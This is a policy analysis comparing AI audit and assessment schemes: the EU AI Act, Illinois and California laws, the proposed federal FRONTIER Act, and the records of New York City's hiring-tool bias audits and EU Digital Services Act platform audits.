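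Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025. A company that does not sign must find another way to show the Commission that it complies with the Act, and this need not include outside evaluation. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve the Code through a formal legal act, on the grounds that codes of this kind have limited legal effect.

The AI Office can evaluate a model itself when a provider's documents are not enough to show whether the provider complies with the Act. It can also do so to investigate systemic risk, especially after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Office can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. If a provider refuses, the Commission has been able since August 2026 to fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The experts would work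 for the Commission and would not depend on the provider for business, so this power is the Act's best protection against a lenient evaluation. But the AI Office does not have to use it, and a developer can release a model without waiting for the Office to test it.

### Whether self-assessment is enough

One argument for letting most providers assess themselves is that Europe does not have enough notified bodies to examine every hiring and credit-scoring tool. Licensing many new bodies quickly would risk lenient assessments, as with the new garages in New York. EU policy is also to choose the least burdensome procedure that suits a product and its hazards. A provider that assesses itself remains responsible for the result, since the CE mark does not protect it from product liability claims.

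Authorities can also investigate self-assessed systems after they go on sale. They are entitled to the provider's documentation and to the data used to train and test the system. They can demand the source code if they need it to judge compliance and other checks have not been enough. These powers are arguably stronger than those of many private auditors.

Jacobs and colleagues object that self-assessment happens only once. A hiring tool may become more biased as its own past decisions feed back into its data, and no outsider has to check whether the provider is still following its procedures. All four work for Germany's national accreditation body, which would have more work if more systems needed outside assessment, but they read the Act correctly. Soder and Oueslati add that testers of general-purpose models have wide discretion over methods, so a developer that tests itself can choose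 tests it expects to pass.

The objections are most convincing for harms that individuals can't easily detect, such as bias in hiring. In such cases, fear of liability does little to keep providers honest, and their honesty depends on whether an authority inspects their documentation.

The Act does not require authorities to inspect any set share of self-assessed systems, or to repeat a sample of notified bodies' tests. This is its most serious omission, given the evidence from Gujarat on back-checks. Authorities could begin such checks under their existing powers if they had the staff.

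Random checks would also help settle the argument over self-assessment. The Act lets the Commission extend notified-body assessment to hiring, credit scoring and the other listed uses without a new law. It must first consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether there are enough notified bodies. If authorities investigate only after complaints, the Commission will have little evidence of how well self-assessment prevents harm.

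## How American laws and bills set up independent AI audits

The EU leaves outside evaluation of general-purpose AI models to a voluntary code. In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of the largest AI developers. California followed in September with a voluntary scheme for designating assessors. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would require two kinds of assessment nationwide and override Illinois's audit requirement. Connecticut has set up a pilot, Virginia is studying the idea, and bills are pending in New York.

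### Annual audits in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies its audit rules to "large frontier developers", defined as companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The rules would not cover a small company like the triage tool's maker, but they may cover the company whose model the tool uses.

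From January 2028, Illinois law requires each large frontier developer to publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a written account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also be of a kind listed in the law, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Every year, the developer must hire an outside auditor to check its compliance. California and New York have similar laws but don't require these audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

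The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on what the auditor finds. The report must list the audit staff and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it.

These rules make it harder for a developer to buy a clean report, but one that dislikes this year's report can still hire another auditor next year. Illinois does not license auditors, rotate them or repeat a sample of their work. The law also does not define "financial interest". The term presumably covers shares, but an auditor could argue that it excludes a consulting contract like the one Arthur Andersen had with Enron.

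The rules on access are stronger. The auditor can see everything it reasonably needs, including the full versions of documents that the developer publishes only in part. To protect its secrets, the developer may insist that the auditor read documents on the developer's premises and take no notes. This could make the audit hard to check, because an inspector who later reviewed the auditor's files might find little evidence.

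Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It sends the same redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The developer chooses what to redact, for example to protect trade secrets or public safety, and must explain its redactions. If the two offices ask to see the report, the developer may still redact it. The Illinois General Assembly exempted full versions from freedom of information requests, which shows it foresaw that the offices might obtain them, but it gave the offices no simple right to demand one.

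A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework can be fined as much as $1 million the first time and $3 million each time after that, and only the Attorney General can bring a case, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). For the smallest company covered, $3 million is 0.6% of annual revenue. An auditor that reports a breach gives the Attorney General evidence against its own client.

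The main weakness is that the auditor checks the developer against promises the developer wrote. Suppose one developer promises to "assess biological risks before release", and another promises to run five named tests and delay release if the model raises a novice's success rate by ten percentage points. The second promise is far more useful to the public but much easier to break. Illinois lists ten topics that a framework must cover but sets no minimum level of safety, so a cautious lawyer would advise a developer to write vague promises.

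### Designation and registration in California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two connected laws on 9 September 2026. SB 813 lets the state recognise assessors with proven expertise, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors.

The state's Government Operations Agency runs both schemes. The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that legislators removed a proposed new AI safety commission, which some summaries of the bill still mention. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency itself designates assessors as independent verification organizations (IVOs). By January 2028, it must publish its criteria, which must cover an applicant's ability to measure the risks of an AI system, its technical staff and its independence from the companies it assesses. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing IVOs, covering matters such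 as conflicts of interest, false statements and lapses in cybersecurity.

An IVO may accept a market-rate fee from the company it assesses, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. Using an IVO is voluntary, as the office of the law's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, notes in its announcement, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Each IVO reports annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on changes in its funding, but not on what it found at particular companies, so California could remain unaware that a model an IVO assessed is dangerous.

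An early version of SB 813 offered developers more for taking part. If a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. This resembled one of Ball's compromises for the largest disasters. Under the final law, having had an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. This applies whatever the audit's result, so a developer could cite an unfavourable audit in its defence, though the victim's lawyers would presumably then tell the court what the auditor found.

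Because SB 813 neither requires companies to hire independent verification organizations (IVOs) nor gives them legal protection for doing so, demand for IVOs will have to come from elsewhere. A hospital, for example, could require the maker of a triage tool to hire one. Illinois could also create demand, because its auditors must have "demonstrated competence" but the state does not certify it, and being designated as an IVO by California would be convenient evidence of that competence.

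AB 1405 sets mandatory rules for auditors but does not require developers to commission audits. From January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" AI audit without registering, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). SB 813 uses "covered audit" to mean an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Auditors must pay an annual fee, give a state agency information about themselves and display their registration number in advertisements. Anyone can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register or refer it to the Attorney General. The digest does not mention a test of competence, so a hospital cannot assume that a registered auditor is competent.

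Legislators weakened the rules on moving between auditing and industry. Earlier versions of AB 1405 banned auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final law bans them from seeking or accepting a job with a client during the audit. It also generally bans relationships that could reasonably be expected to impair their independence. An auditor could apparently still ask a client for a job days after giving it a favourable report.

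Running the register may be expensive. The agency estimated that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). If fees from 50 auditors had to cover $5 million, each would pay $100,000 a year, which could keep small assessors out of the market. The state could avoid this by paying part of the cost from taxes.

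### Which companies the FRONTIER Act would cover

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill proposed by three Republicans and three Democrats, would set up a national system of AI audits. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that they took it from a broader bill, the Great American AI Act. As of September 2026, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no step after the bill's referral to two committees in July. Eleven AI bills cleared committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

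The bill covers any company that has trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. It adds outside assessment at two levels, depending on a company's revenue and AI spending over the previous three years.

| Developer | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Outside assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other frontier developers | Any | Any | None required |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Annual compliance audit |
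| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Annual compliance audit and continuing assessment by an IVO |

A start-up that earned $100 million and spent $2 billion on AI over three years would need a federal audit but not an Illinois one. A company that earned $600 million a year but spent $800 million on AI over three years would need an Illinois audit but not a federal one.

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise all these thresholds but not lower them. This is risky for the computing threshold because, as training methods improve, developers can build more dangerous models with less computation, and the Under Secretary could not extend the law to cover them.

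### Compliance and adequacy

The federal compliance audit provisions copy much of the Illinois wording, including the rules on fees and financial interests, but they improve on Illinois in two ways. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks, which could rule out the vaguest promises. A developer that redacted a published report would have to send the Under Secretary the full version.

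An IVO would have a harder job, because it would judge whether the developer's precautions are good enough. If a framework promises a test of whether a model helps novices make a toxin, the compliance auditor checks that the developer ran it. The IVO would assess whether the test would have caught a dangerous model, and whether the safeguards are strong enough given the result. It would also examine how the developer uses models internally.

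Under the bill, precautions are good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, given the likelihood and size of both. For example, a model expected to produce $20 billion in benefits would pass despite a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, because the expected damage is $10 billion. A developer that predicted larger benefits could therefore justify greater danger.

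This standard is awkward for a safety assessor to apply. An expert in biological weapons may have no special ability to forecast a model's economic value, and the developer would supply most of the figures. The people at risk may also gain little from the model. The Under Secretary could reduce these problems through the regulations on how IVOs conduct assessments, for example by requiring IVOs to report the risk separately from the benefits.

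The developer would choose a licensed IVO and presumably pay it. Oddly, the bill bans fees that depend on the result and financial interests for compliance auditors, whose audit is simpler, but leaves IVOs' conflicts of interest to regulations that the Under Secretary must issue within 180 days. Those regulations could be stricter than the bill's rules for compliance auditors, or weaker if the industry captured the official writing them.

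### How an IVO would lose its licence

To get a licence, an IVO would submit a plan describing its methods, its staff and how it would keep up with new technology. The Under Secretary could grant the licence only after finding every part of the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. Panels of experts on particular risks would advise.

Under the bill's most distinctive rule, an IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate protection, unless it could show that it had reported the fault and recommended adequate fixes, and that the failure happened because the developer did not make them.

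This partly avoids a problem with applying Gujarat's back-checks to AI, because the Under Secretary would not have to decide whether the IVO had lied, been careless or made an honest mistake. Showing that the protection was inadequate would be enough, and the IVO would have to prove its excuse. A repeat assessment could expose the fault before it led to a disaster. An IVO would not lose its licence over a developer's failure to act if it had described the problem and the remedy in writing.

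An IVO might respond by listing 200 possible faults, with an expensive fix for each, so that it could later prove it had warned of whatever went wrong. The bill limits this tactic by giving the developer 14 days to say which fixes it will make, and the IVO another seven days to give a signed opinion on whether they are enough. If the developer chose to fix only 50 of the faults, the IVO would have to say whether the other 150 could safely be left alone.

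More seriously, the rule punishes IVOs for dangers nobody could have foreseen. That risk may deter careful firms from entering the business but not reckless ones. The Under Secretary could soften the rule by judging protection by what experts knew at the time, but would then have to decide what a competent IVO should have noticed, as with an ordinary back-check.

The threat of losing its licence also deters an IVO more when it has more clients. In the earlier example, honest reporting cost an assessor $2 million on average, and each client was worth $4 million. An IVO with six clients stands to lose $20 million from the other five, so it reports honestly if a false report carries more than a 10% chance of losing the licence. With only two clients, that chance must exceed 50%. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Representative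 Scott Franklin, one of the sponsors, says the bill focuses on a "handful of companies", so some IVOs may well have only one or two clients.

Revocation could also leave several developers without an assessor at once, which gives the Under Secretary a reason not to find fault. The FRONTIER Act has no grace period like the EU's, although the regulations might add one.

### Immunity for IVOs

A dishonest IVO would mainly risk losing its licence, because the bill protects licensed IVOs from lawsuits over losses caused by the catastrophic risks of the models they assess. The only exception is for deaths and serious injuries, where the victims or their representatives would need "clear and convincing" evidence that the IVO's wilful misconduct caused the harm. If an IVO lied in a report and the lie contributed to a cyberattack that destroyed $2 billion of property but hurt nobody, the owners could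 not sue the IVO.

The bill also bans IVOs from knowingly misleading anyone in their reports but sets no fine for doing so, though general federal law against lying to officials would presumably still apply. A developer that misleads the Under Secretary in its response to an assessment could pay up to $1 million a day.

Some immunity makes sense, because one disaster could bankrupt any assessor, and fear of that could drive all assessors out of the market. But the FRONTIER Act goes further than the good-faith protection Brundage and colleagues recommend, because it also covers careless assessors. Unlike Ball's proposal, it does not protect developers from lawsuits, so they still have a financial reason to want a thorough assessment.

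### Who would read the reports

An IVO would report at least every six months, and more often if it thought the risks required it. It would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. Unlike audit firms inspected by the PCAOB, the developer would therefore have no formal opportunity to contest a draft, although the bill does not ban informal drafts. If new information undermined an earlier favourable report, the IVO would have seven days to send a correction, which should stop a developer from relying on an outdated report for long.

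The Under Secretary would have explicit power to order another assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. The evidence from Gujarat supports such back-checks. But the Under Secretary would not have to order any, or to use a different IVO for them. A requirement to repeat a random share of assessments would be harder for a captured official to avoid.

State attorneys general could sign up to receive the reports, challenge redactions and sue developers for breaking the rules. They would play much the same role as the public interest groups that Ayres and Braithwaite want to bring into regulation. A developer that had won over the Under Secretary would still have to worry about a state attorney general from another political party. The federal Attorney General could pause a state's case by suing over the same violations, but even a weak federal case would at least attract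 attention.

The public would see a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. The GAO would report to Congress every year on the number of IVOs, their capacity and their independence from the AI industry. The GAO does not answer to the Under Secretary, so it could point out that IVOs depended on the industry even if Commerce officials preferred to overlook it. But it could only recommend changes, and the OCC rejected most of its recommendations on bank supervision.

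### Emergency orders

If an IVO concludes that a model's weak protection poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The 72 hours start only when the IVO reaches that conclusion, so a hesitant IVO could delay the report by continuing to investigate. Once told, the Secretary could suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use, but would not have to act.

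The Secretary first issues a provisional order, normally after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem, though in an urgent case the order can come before that chance. The provisional order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it and lasts at most 45 days. The developer has ten days to request a hearing. The Secretary must justify the order at the hearing and decide within 30 days of the request. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it after making a new finding of imminent risk.

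The timetable is tight for the government as well. If the developer asks for a hearing on day 10 and the Secretary decides on day 40, only five days remain to issue a final order. The provisional order lapses after day 45, and the Secretary cannot issue another one on the same facts. A developer could gain from the delay, even if its model was still dangerous.

Courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until a final order replaced it. A federal court in Washington, D.C., could then set aside a final order that was arbitrary or unlawful, but the order would stay in force during the case unless the court decided otherwise. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violations could lead to up to ten years in prison.

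These powers could do great damage if misused, since 45 days is a long time when AI companies are competing. The bill therefore requires the Secretary to notify Congress within three days and to publish final orders. It also makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would stop an administration from using another law to avoid the hearings and deadlines.

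### Which state laws would disappear

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from setting new obligations for AI developers on transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers manage those risks, and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. The word "new" could cause disputes, because Illinois might argue that obligations already in force are not new.

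California's new audit laws would probably survive, since SB 813 is voluntary and AB 1405 regulates auditors. States could still regulate deployers. For example, Illinois could set rules for how hospitals use triage tools, as long as it did not regulate how developers build or test their models.

The bill would remove some protections without replacing them. The company in the earlier example, with revenue of $600 million a year and AI spending of $800 million over three years, would no longer face an Illinois audit and would not face a federal one. The ban on state rules would also take effect as soon as the bill became law, while federal compliance audits would begin a year later. Very large developers would have up to a year after the first suitable IVO was licensed to hire one. If Congress passed the bill in mid-2027, Illinois's first audits might never happen, and the first IVO reports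 might not appear until 2029.

A draft that Trahan and Obernolte released in June would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July bill would override them with no end date. Illinois had chosen a more cautious way to avoid duplication. Its law lets a developer comply by following a federal law, but only if that law requires audits that are at least substantially equivalent. Congress could avoid both gaps by letting state audits continue until a federal assessor had reported on the same developer.

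### The schemes side by side

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | FRONTIER Act compliance audit | FRONTIER Act IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Status** | Law; audits from 2028 | Law; voluntary for developers | Bill | Bill |
| **Who selects the assessor** | The developer | The company, if it wants an audit | The developer | The developer, from licensed IVOs |
| **Who pays** | The developer | The company may pay | The developer | Presumably the developer |
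| **Who licenses the assessor** | Nobody | The state designates IVOs and registers auditors | Nobody | The Under Secretary |
| **What the government sees** | A redacted report | The IVO's methods | The full report | The full report |
| **Who publishes** | The developer, with redactions | Nobody has to | The developer, with redactions | The developer, with redactions |
| **What the assessor risks** | Lawsuits under general law | Loss of designation or registration; lawsuits under general law | Lawsuits under general law | Loss of licence; almost no lawsuits |

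Every scheme in the table lets the company select its assessor, whereas Gujarat now assigns assessors. None of the schemes requires rotation or a fixed share of back-checks. The IVO assessment does the most to deter false reports, because the assessor could lose its licence, but an assessor that reports honestly may still lose its client.

### What companies and critics want

AI companies want to avoid following different rules in each state. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that the three state frontier laws have nearly identical definitions and requirements, and that OpenAI supports them as the basis for a national standard. OpenAI calls this "reverse federalism", meaning that states create a common rulebook before Congress does. Only Illinois requires audits, so they are not among the shared requirements that OpenAI endorses. Because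 the state laws are so similar, one of the sponsors' arguments for the FRONTIER Act, that it would prevent a patchwork of state rules, is weaker.

Audits are more controversial than transparency. Some industry groups object to the Illinois requirement, according to Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill*, while a safety group told Roll Call that the June draft of the federal bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. McNerney justified California's law by saying that Washington was "unable or unwilling" to assess those dangers. The FRONTIER Act would address that complaint but would prevent states from requiring more.

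## What happened where algorithm audits are already required

Illinois's audits of frontier developers do not start until 2028, but two older mandates have already produced public reports. New York City has required bias audits of some hiring software since July 2023. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms, which published their first reports in late 2024.

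### What New York's bias audit measures

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers "automated employment decision tools", meaning software that scores or sorts candidates for a job or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

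The auditor compares how often the tool favours different groups. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 100 men and 84 women. The selection rates are 50% and 42%, and dividing the women's rate by the men's gives women an "impact ratio" of 0.84. If the tool gives scores instead, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The audit covers sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of these, but not age or disability.

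US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.5 complies as long as it publishes the figure, although a rejected candidate could use that figure in a lawsuit under other laws.

Missing data can make a ratio misleading. Suppose another 20 applicants did not state their sex. If all of them were women whom the tool rejected, the true ratio would be 0.76 instead of 0.84. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) analysed all the bias audits the researchers could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, 116 in total. In 83% of them, some applicants' sex or race was missing. Of the ratios for which the researchers could calculate a worst case, 70% could have been below 0.8. That assumes all the applicants with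 missing data belonged to the group in question, which is unlikely. If they had the same mix of backgrounds as the other applicants, the figure falls to 28%.

Some audits used no data from real applicants. The law allows test data when there are too few real cases, and 16% of the audit reports relied on it. In some of those reports, a random number generator produced the scores, so the results did not measure how the tool treats people.

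### The employer decides whether the law applies

New York City's Local Law 144 applies only if a tool "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool does so if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies can therefore use the same tool and only one will need an audit, but outsiders cannot see how much weight an employer gives a tool's output. According to *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), industry lobbying narrowed the definition so much that most companies considered their tools exempt.

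In late 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for audits as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer (*Null Compliance*, 2024). Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit report and 13 a notice to candidates. The true posting rate may be even lower, because the researchers drew their sample from a list that included employers already known to have published audits. But the students did not apply for jobs, so they would have missed any notices that employers sent only to applicants.

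The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law. An employer without a report might not use such a tool, or might have decided its tool is exempt. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because nobody outside the company can tell whether it has complied. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York, so the law may have changed some behaviour without producing an audit.

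The published results probably make hiring tools look fairer than they are. Only 9 of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues found were below 0.8, yet auditors said in interviews that many tools on the market, and perhaps most, score below that. Several auditors had clients that paid for an audit and then declined to post it. That may have been a sensible choice, because the city's maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to about $550,000 a year, and a discrimination case could cost much more.

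The results look worse in the later collection by Gerchick and colleagues, where 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. The two figures are not directly comparable, because one audit contains many ratios.

### What the auditors could and could not do

Between July 2023 and January 2024, Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other practitioners, whose main practical problem was getting data. The law puts duties on the employer, but the company that developed the tool often holds the data and may withhold it to protect trade secrets. Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the city's rules leave auditors to work out how to get access to an algorithm and what evidence to collect.

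This freedom also makes cheating easy. One auditor said that anyone acting in bad faith could pick the rows of data that would give "stellar results". Some auditors guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, which the rules forbid. One client had no data on its applicants' sex and assumed that half were women.

The auditors also disagreed about what independence requires. The law bars an auditor from having a financial interest in the employer or the tool's developer, but some auditors thought they could still sell advice to the companies they audited. Two interviewees said that wider consulting paid better than the audits. Arthur Andersen had the same conflict of interest at Enron, on a much larger scale. Some employers had used another department of their own company as the independent auditor.

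Even a careful and honest auditor could achieve little, because the employer decided whether to commission an audit, could withhold the result at little risk, and had no duty under this law to fix a biased tool. The interviews suggest a modest benefit, as some clients began to document their AI systems and discuss how they used them. But of the 42 people invited to interview, those who accepted may have been more conscientious than the rest.

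### A regulator that waited for complaints

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. Candidates who do not know that a tool rejected them have no reason to complain, and those who do complain may not get through. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, tested the city's helpline and found 75% of the test calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one test caller was told to complain to the employer.

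The Comptroller's review, published in December 2025, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". The department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, on matters such as the auditor's independence and the data used. Nobody has confirmed these violations, but the gap suggests that the department's checks were superficial.

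The choice of companies was a larger problem. The department took all 32 from researchers' and campaigners' lists of employers that had published audits. It therefore checked employers that had at least tried to comply, and not those that had published nothing.

Wright and colleagues believed that the department had no power to investigate without a complaint, but the Comptroller concluded that it had this power and rarely used it. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising to handle complaints better and to get technical help when reviewing audits. It declined to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the ones the Comptroller had flagged. It said it had limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, though such evidence is hard to find without investigating. Timko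 and Schmidt's firm, DCI Consulting, would gain from stricter enforcement, since it produced a fifth of the audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.

The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how the tools affect employees.

### Yearly audits of the largest platforms

The DSA's audit rules apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission designates the companies covered, whereas companies in New York decide for themselves whether they are covered. Each designated company must hire an auditor every year to check its compliance with the Act. The audited duties range from publishing clear terms and conditions to assessing "systemic risks", such as harm to public health or civic debate.

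The platform selects and pays its auditor, but Article 37 of the Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, sets limits. An auditor may not sell the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before or after the audit. The fee may not depend on the result, and an auditor may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row.

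The auditor's opinion can be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", under the provisions quoted in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023). Unless the opinion is "positive", the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) explains that the auditor must reach "a reasonable level of assurance", which in auditing means high but not absolute confidence. The platform publishes the report with its response to the recommendations.

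KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds. KPMG audits some of these platforms itself.

| | 2024 reports | 2025 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms and search engines | 19 | 23 |
| Duties with a positive opinion | 72% | 79% |
| Duties with a positive opinion and comments | 17% | 15% |
| Duties with a negative opinion | 11% | 6% |

*Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten, 2026) reports that every audit report in the first round except Wikipedia's contained negative conclusions. In the second round, 19 of the 23 overall opinions were negative. Platforms most often failed in their duty to promptly tell anyone who reports illegal content what the platform decided and how to challenge the decision. 43% of the 2025 reports gave a negative opinion on this duty.

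Part of the improvement between the two rounds may not be real. The percentages in each column cover only the duties that auditors judged. If an auditor gives a negative opinion one year and no opinion the next, the share of negative opinions falls even if the platform has changed nothing. The second round also included four platforms that were not in the first.

### Where auditors declined to judge

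Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. Their industry group advised that auditors should often give no conclusion on a duty if the Commission was already investigating the platform's compliance with it, because the Commission might hold evidence the auditor had not seen. EY gave no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's duties for this reason.

In the first audits under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), auditors gave the public no opinion on some of the duties that the platforms were most likely to have broken. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, finds no basis in the Act for withholding an opinion. Missing evidence is a weak excuse, since auditors can form an opinion on the evidence they have and state its limits. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, suspects that the auditors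 feared legal trouble if the European Commission later disagreed with them.

Auditors also avoided deciding what the law requires. Under its contract with Meta, EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation, so it relied on Meta's own definitions where they existed. For example, Facebook defined a "timely" decision on a user's complaint as one made within 72 hours. Publishing such definitions lets regulators and users challenge them, but a platform is likely to meet a deadline it sets for itself.

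The reports were weakest on recommendation algorithms. For YouTube, EY checked that the main factors behind its recommendations matched the published description, but declined to give any opinion on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of the algorithms. On systemic risks, most auditors checked whether a platform had a documented process for assessing them, not whether its conclusions were right. Auditors had trouble with even simpler duties, and Zornetta (2026), who studied all 19 first-round reports, found significant problems in how they verified what platforms disclose about themselves.

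### X replaces its auditor

The consulting firm FTI, which audited X in the first round, was tougher. It judged whether X complied with the duties that the Commission was investigating, and it was the only auditor to reach negative conclusions on systemic risk. For instance, X told FTI that it had assessed risks from its use of data but could not produce the assessment.

X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, arguing that the Commission might interpret the law differently. For the second round, X hired another firm, BDO, which followed the industry group's advice and gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation. KPMG counted no negative opinions on individual duties for X in that round, but BDO gave a negative overall opinion because of the number of open investigations.

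X's change of auditor looks like the shopping for a lenient assessor that theory predicts, though X may have had other reasons. But only two of the 19 platforms and search engines in both rounds, X and AliExpress, changed auditors. At least 16 therefore kept an auditor that had given them some negative conclusions. Platforms may tolerate criticism of their complaint forms more readily than findings that could support a large fine. The chance of losing the client, which is part of the honesty condition, probably depends on what the auditor criticises.

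### Whether the Commission used the audits

The European Commission wrote in its rules for the audits that audit findings "can meaningfully inform regulatory supervision". It is hard to tell whether they have. By January 2026, the Commission had sent platforms 58 requests for information and opened 15 investigations. Two investigations had ended with binding promises from the platform and one with a €120 million fine, imposed on X in December 2025 over advertising transparency and misleading verification badges.

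The Commission began investigating X in December 2023, nearly a year before the first audit reports came out, so the audits cannot have prompted that case. They may have supplied evidence later, but the Commission bases its decisions on its own findings, and Albert could not establish whether FTI's conclusions played any part. So far the investigations have had a more visible effect on the audits than the other way round. The Commission could correct this by telling auditors that an open investigation does not excuse them from giving an opinion.

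### The two mandates compared

| | New York City | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| **Who decides which companies are covered** | The employer | The Commission |
| **What the auditor checks** | Impact ratios for sex and race | Compliance with a long list of duties |
| **Standard** | A formula with no pass mark | The Act, often as the platform interprets it |
| **Who selects and pays the auditor** | Usually the employer | The platform |
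| **Publication** | A summary on the employer's website | A report without confidential details, and the platform's response |
| **Consequences of a bad result** | No duty to fix the tool | The platform must respond; the Commission can fine it up to 6% of worldwide turnover if it broke the Act |

The DSA has worked better than New York's law at getting companies to commission and publish audits. Temu and XNXX.com had not published theirs by December 2025, but the public could tell that the reports were missing because the Commission had designated both companies. In New York, a missing report does not show that an employer broke the law. The city could fix much of this by requiring an audit for any tool that scores or ranks candidates, as Wright and colleagues suggest, and by collecting the reports in one place.

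Neither record shows whether the audits reduced harm. No study has compared hiring discrimination before and after Local Law 144, and an improved audit opinion does not mean a platform has become safer.

### Lessons for audits of catastrophic risk

Null compliance should be less of a problem with frontier developers. There are few of them, and the laws define them by computing power and revenue, which outsiders can estimate more easily than the weight an employer gives to a score. A frontier auditor also works for the company that built the model, so its client at least has the data. The auditor of a deployer, such as the hospital with the triage tool, would have the same difficulty getting data as New York's auditors.

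Catastrophic risks will be harder to measure. New York's auditors had a formula and thousands of real decisions to apply it to, and their results were still often unreliable. Catastrophic risks have no agreed formula and almost no past cases. They are more like the DSA's systemic risks, where the law is vague and most auditors resorted to checking paperwork. Auditors of frontier AI frameworks will be tempted to do the same, particularly if the law requires them to check only whether the developer kept its own promises. FTI's audit suggests that they can do better, but two rounds of audits, mostly by accounting firms, are limited evidence of what specialists in AI safety would do.

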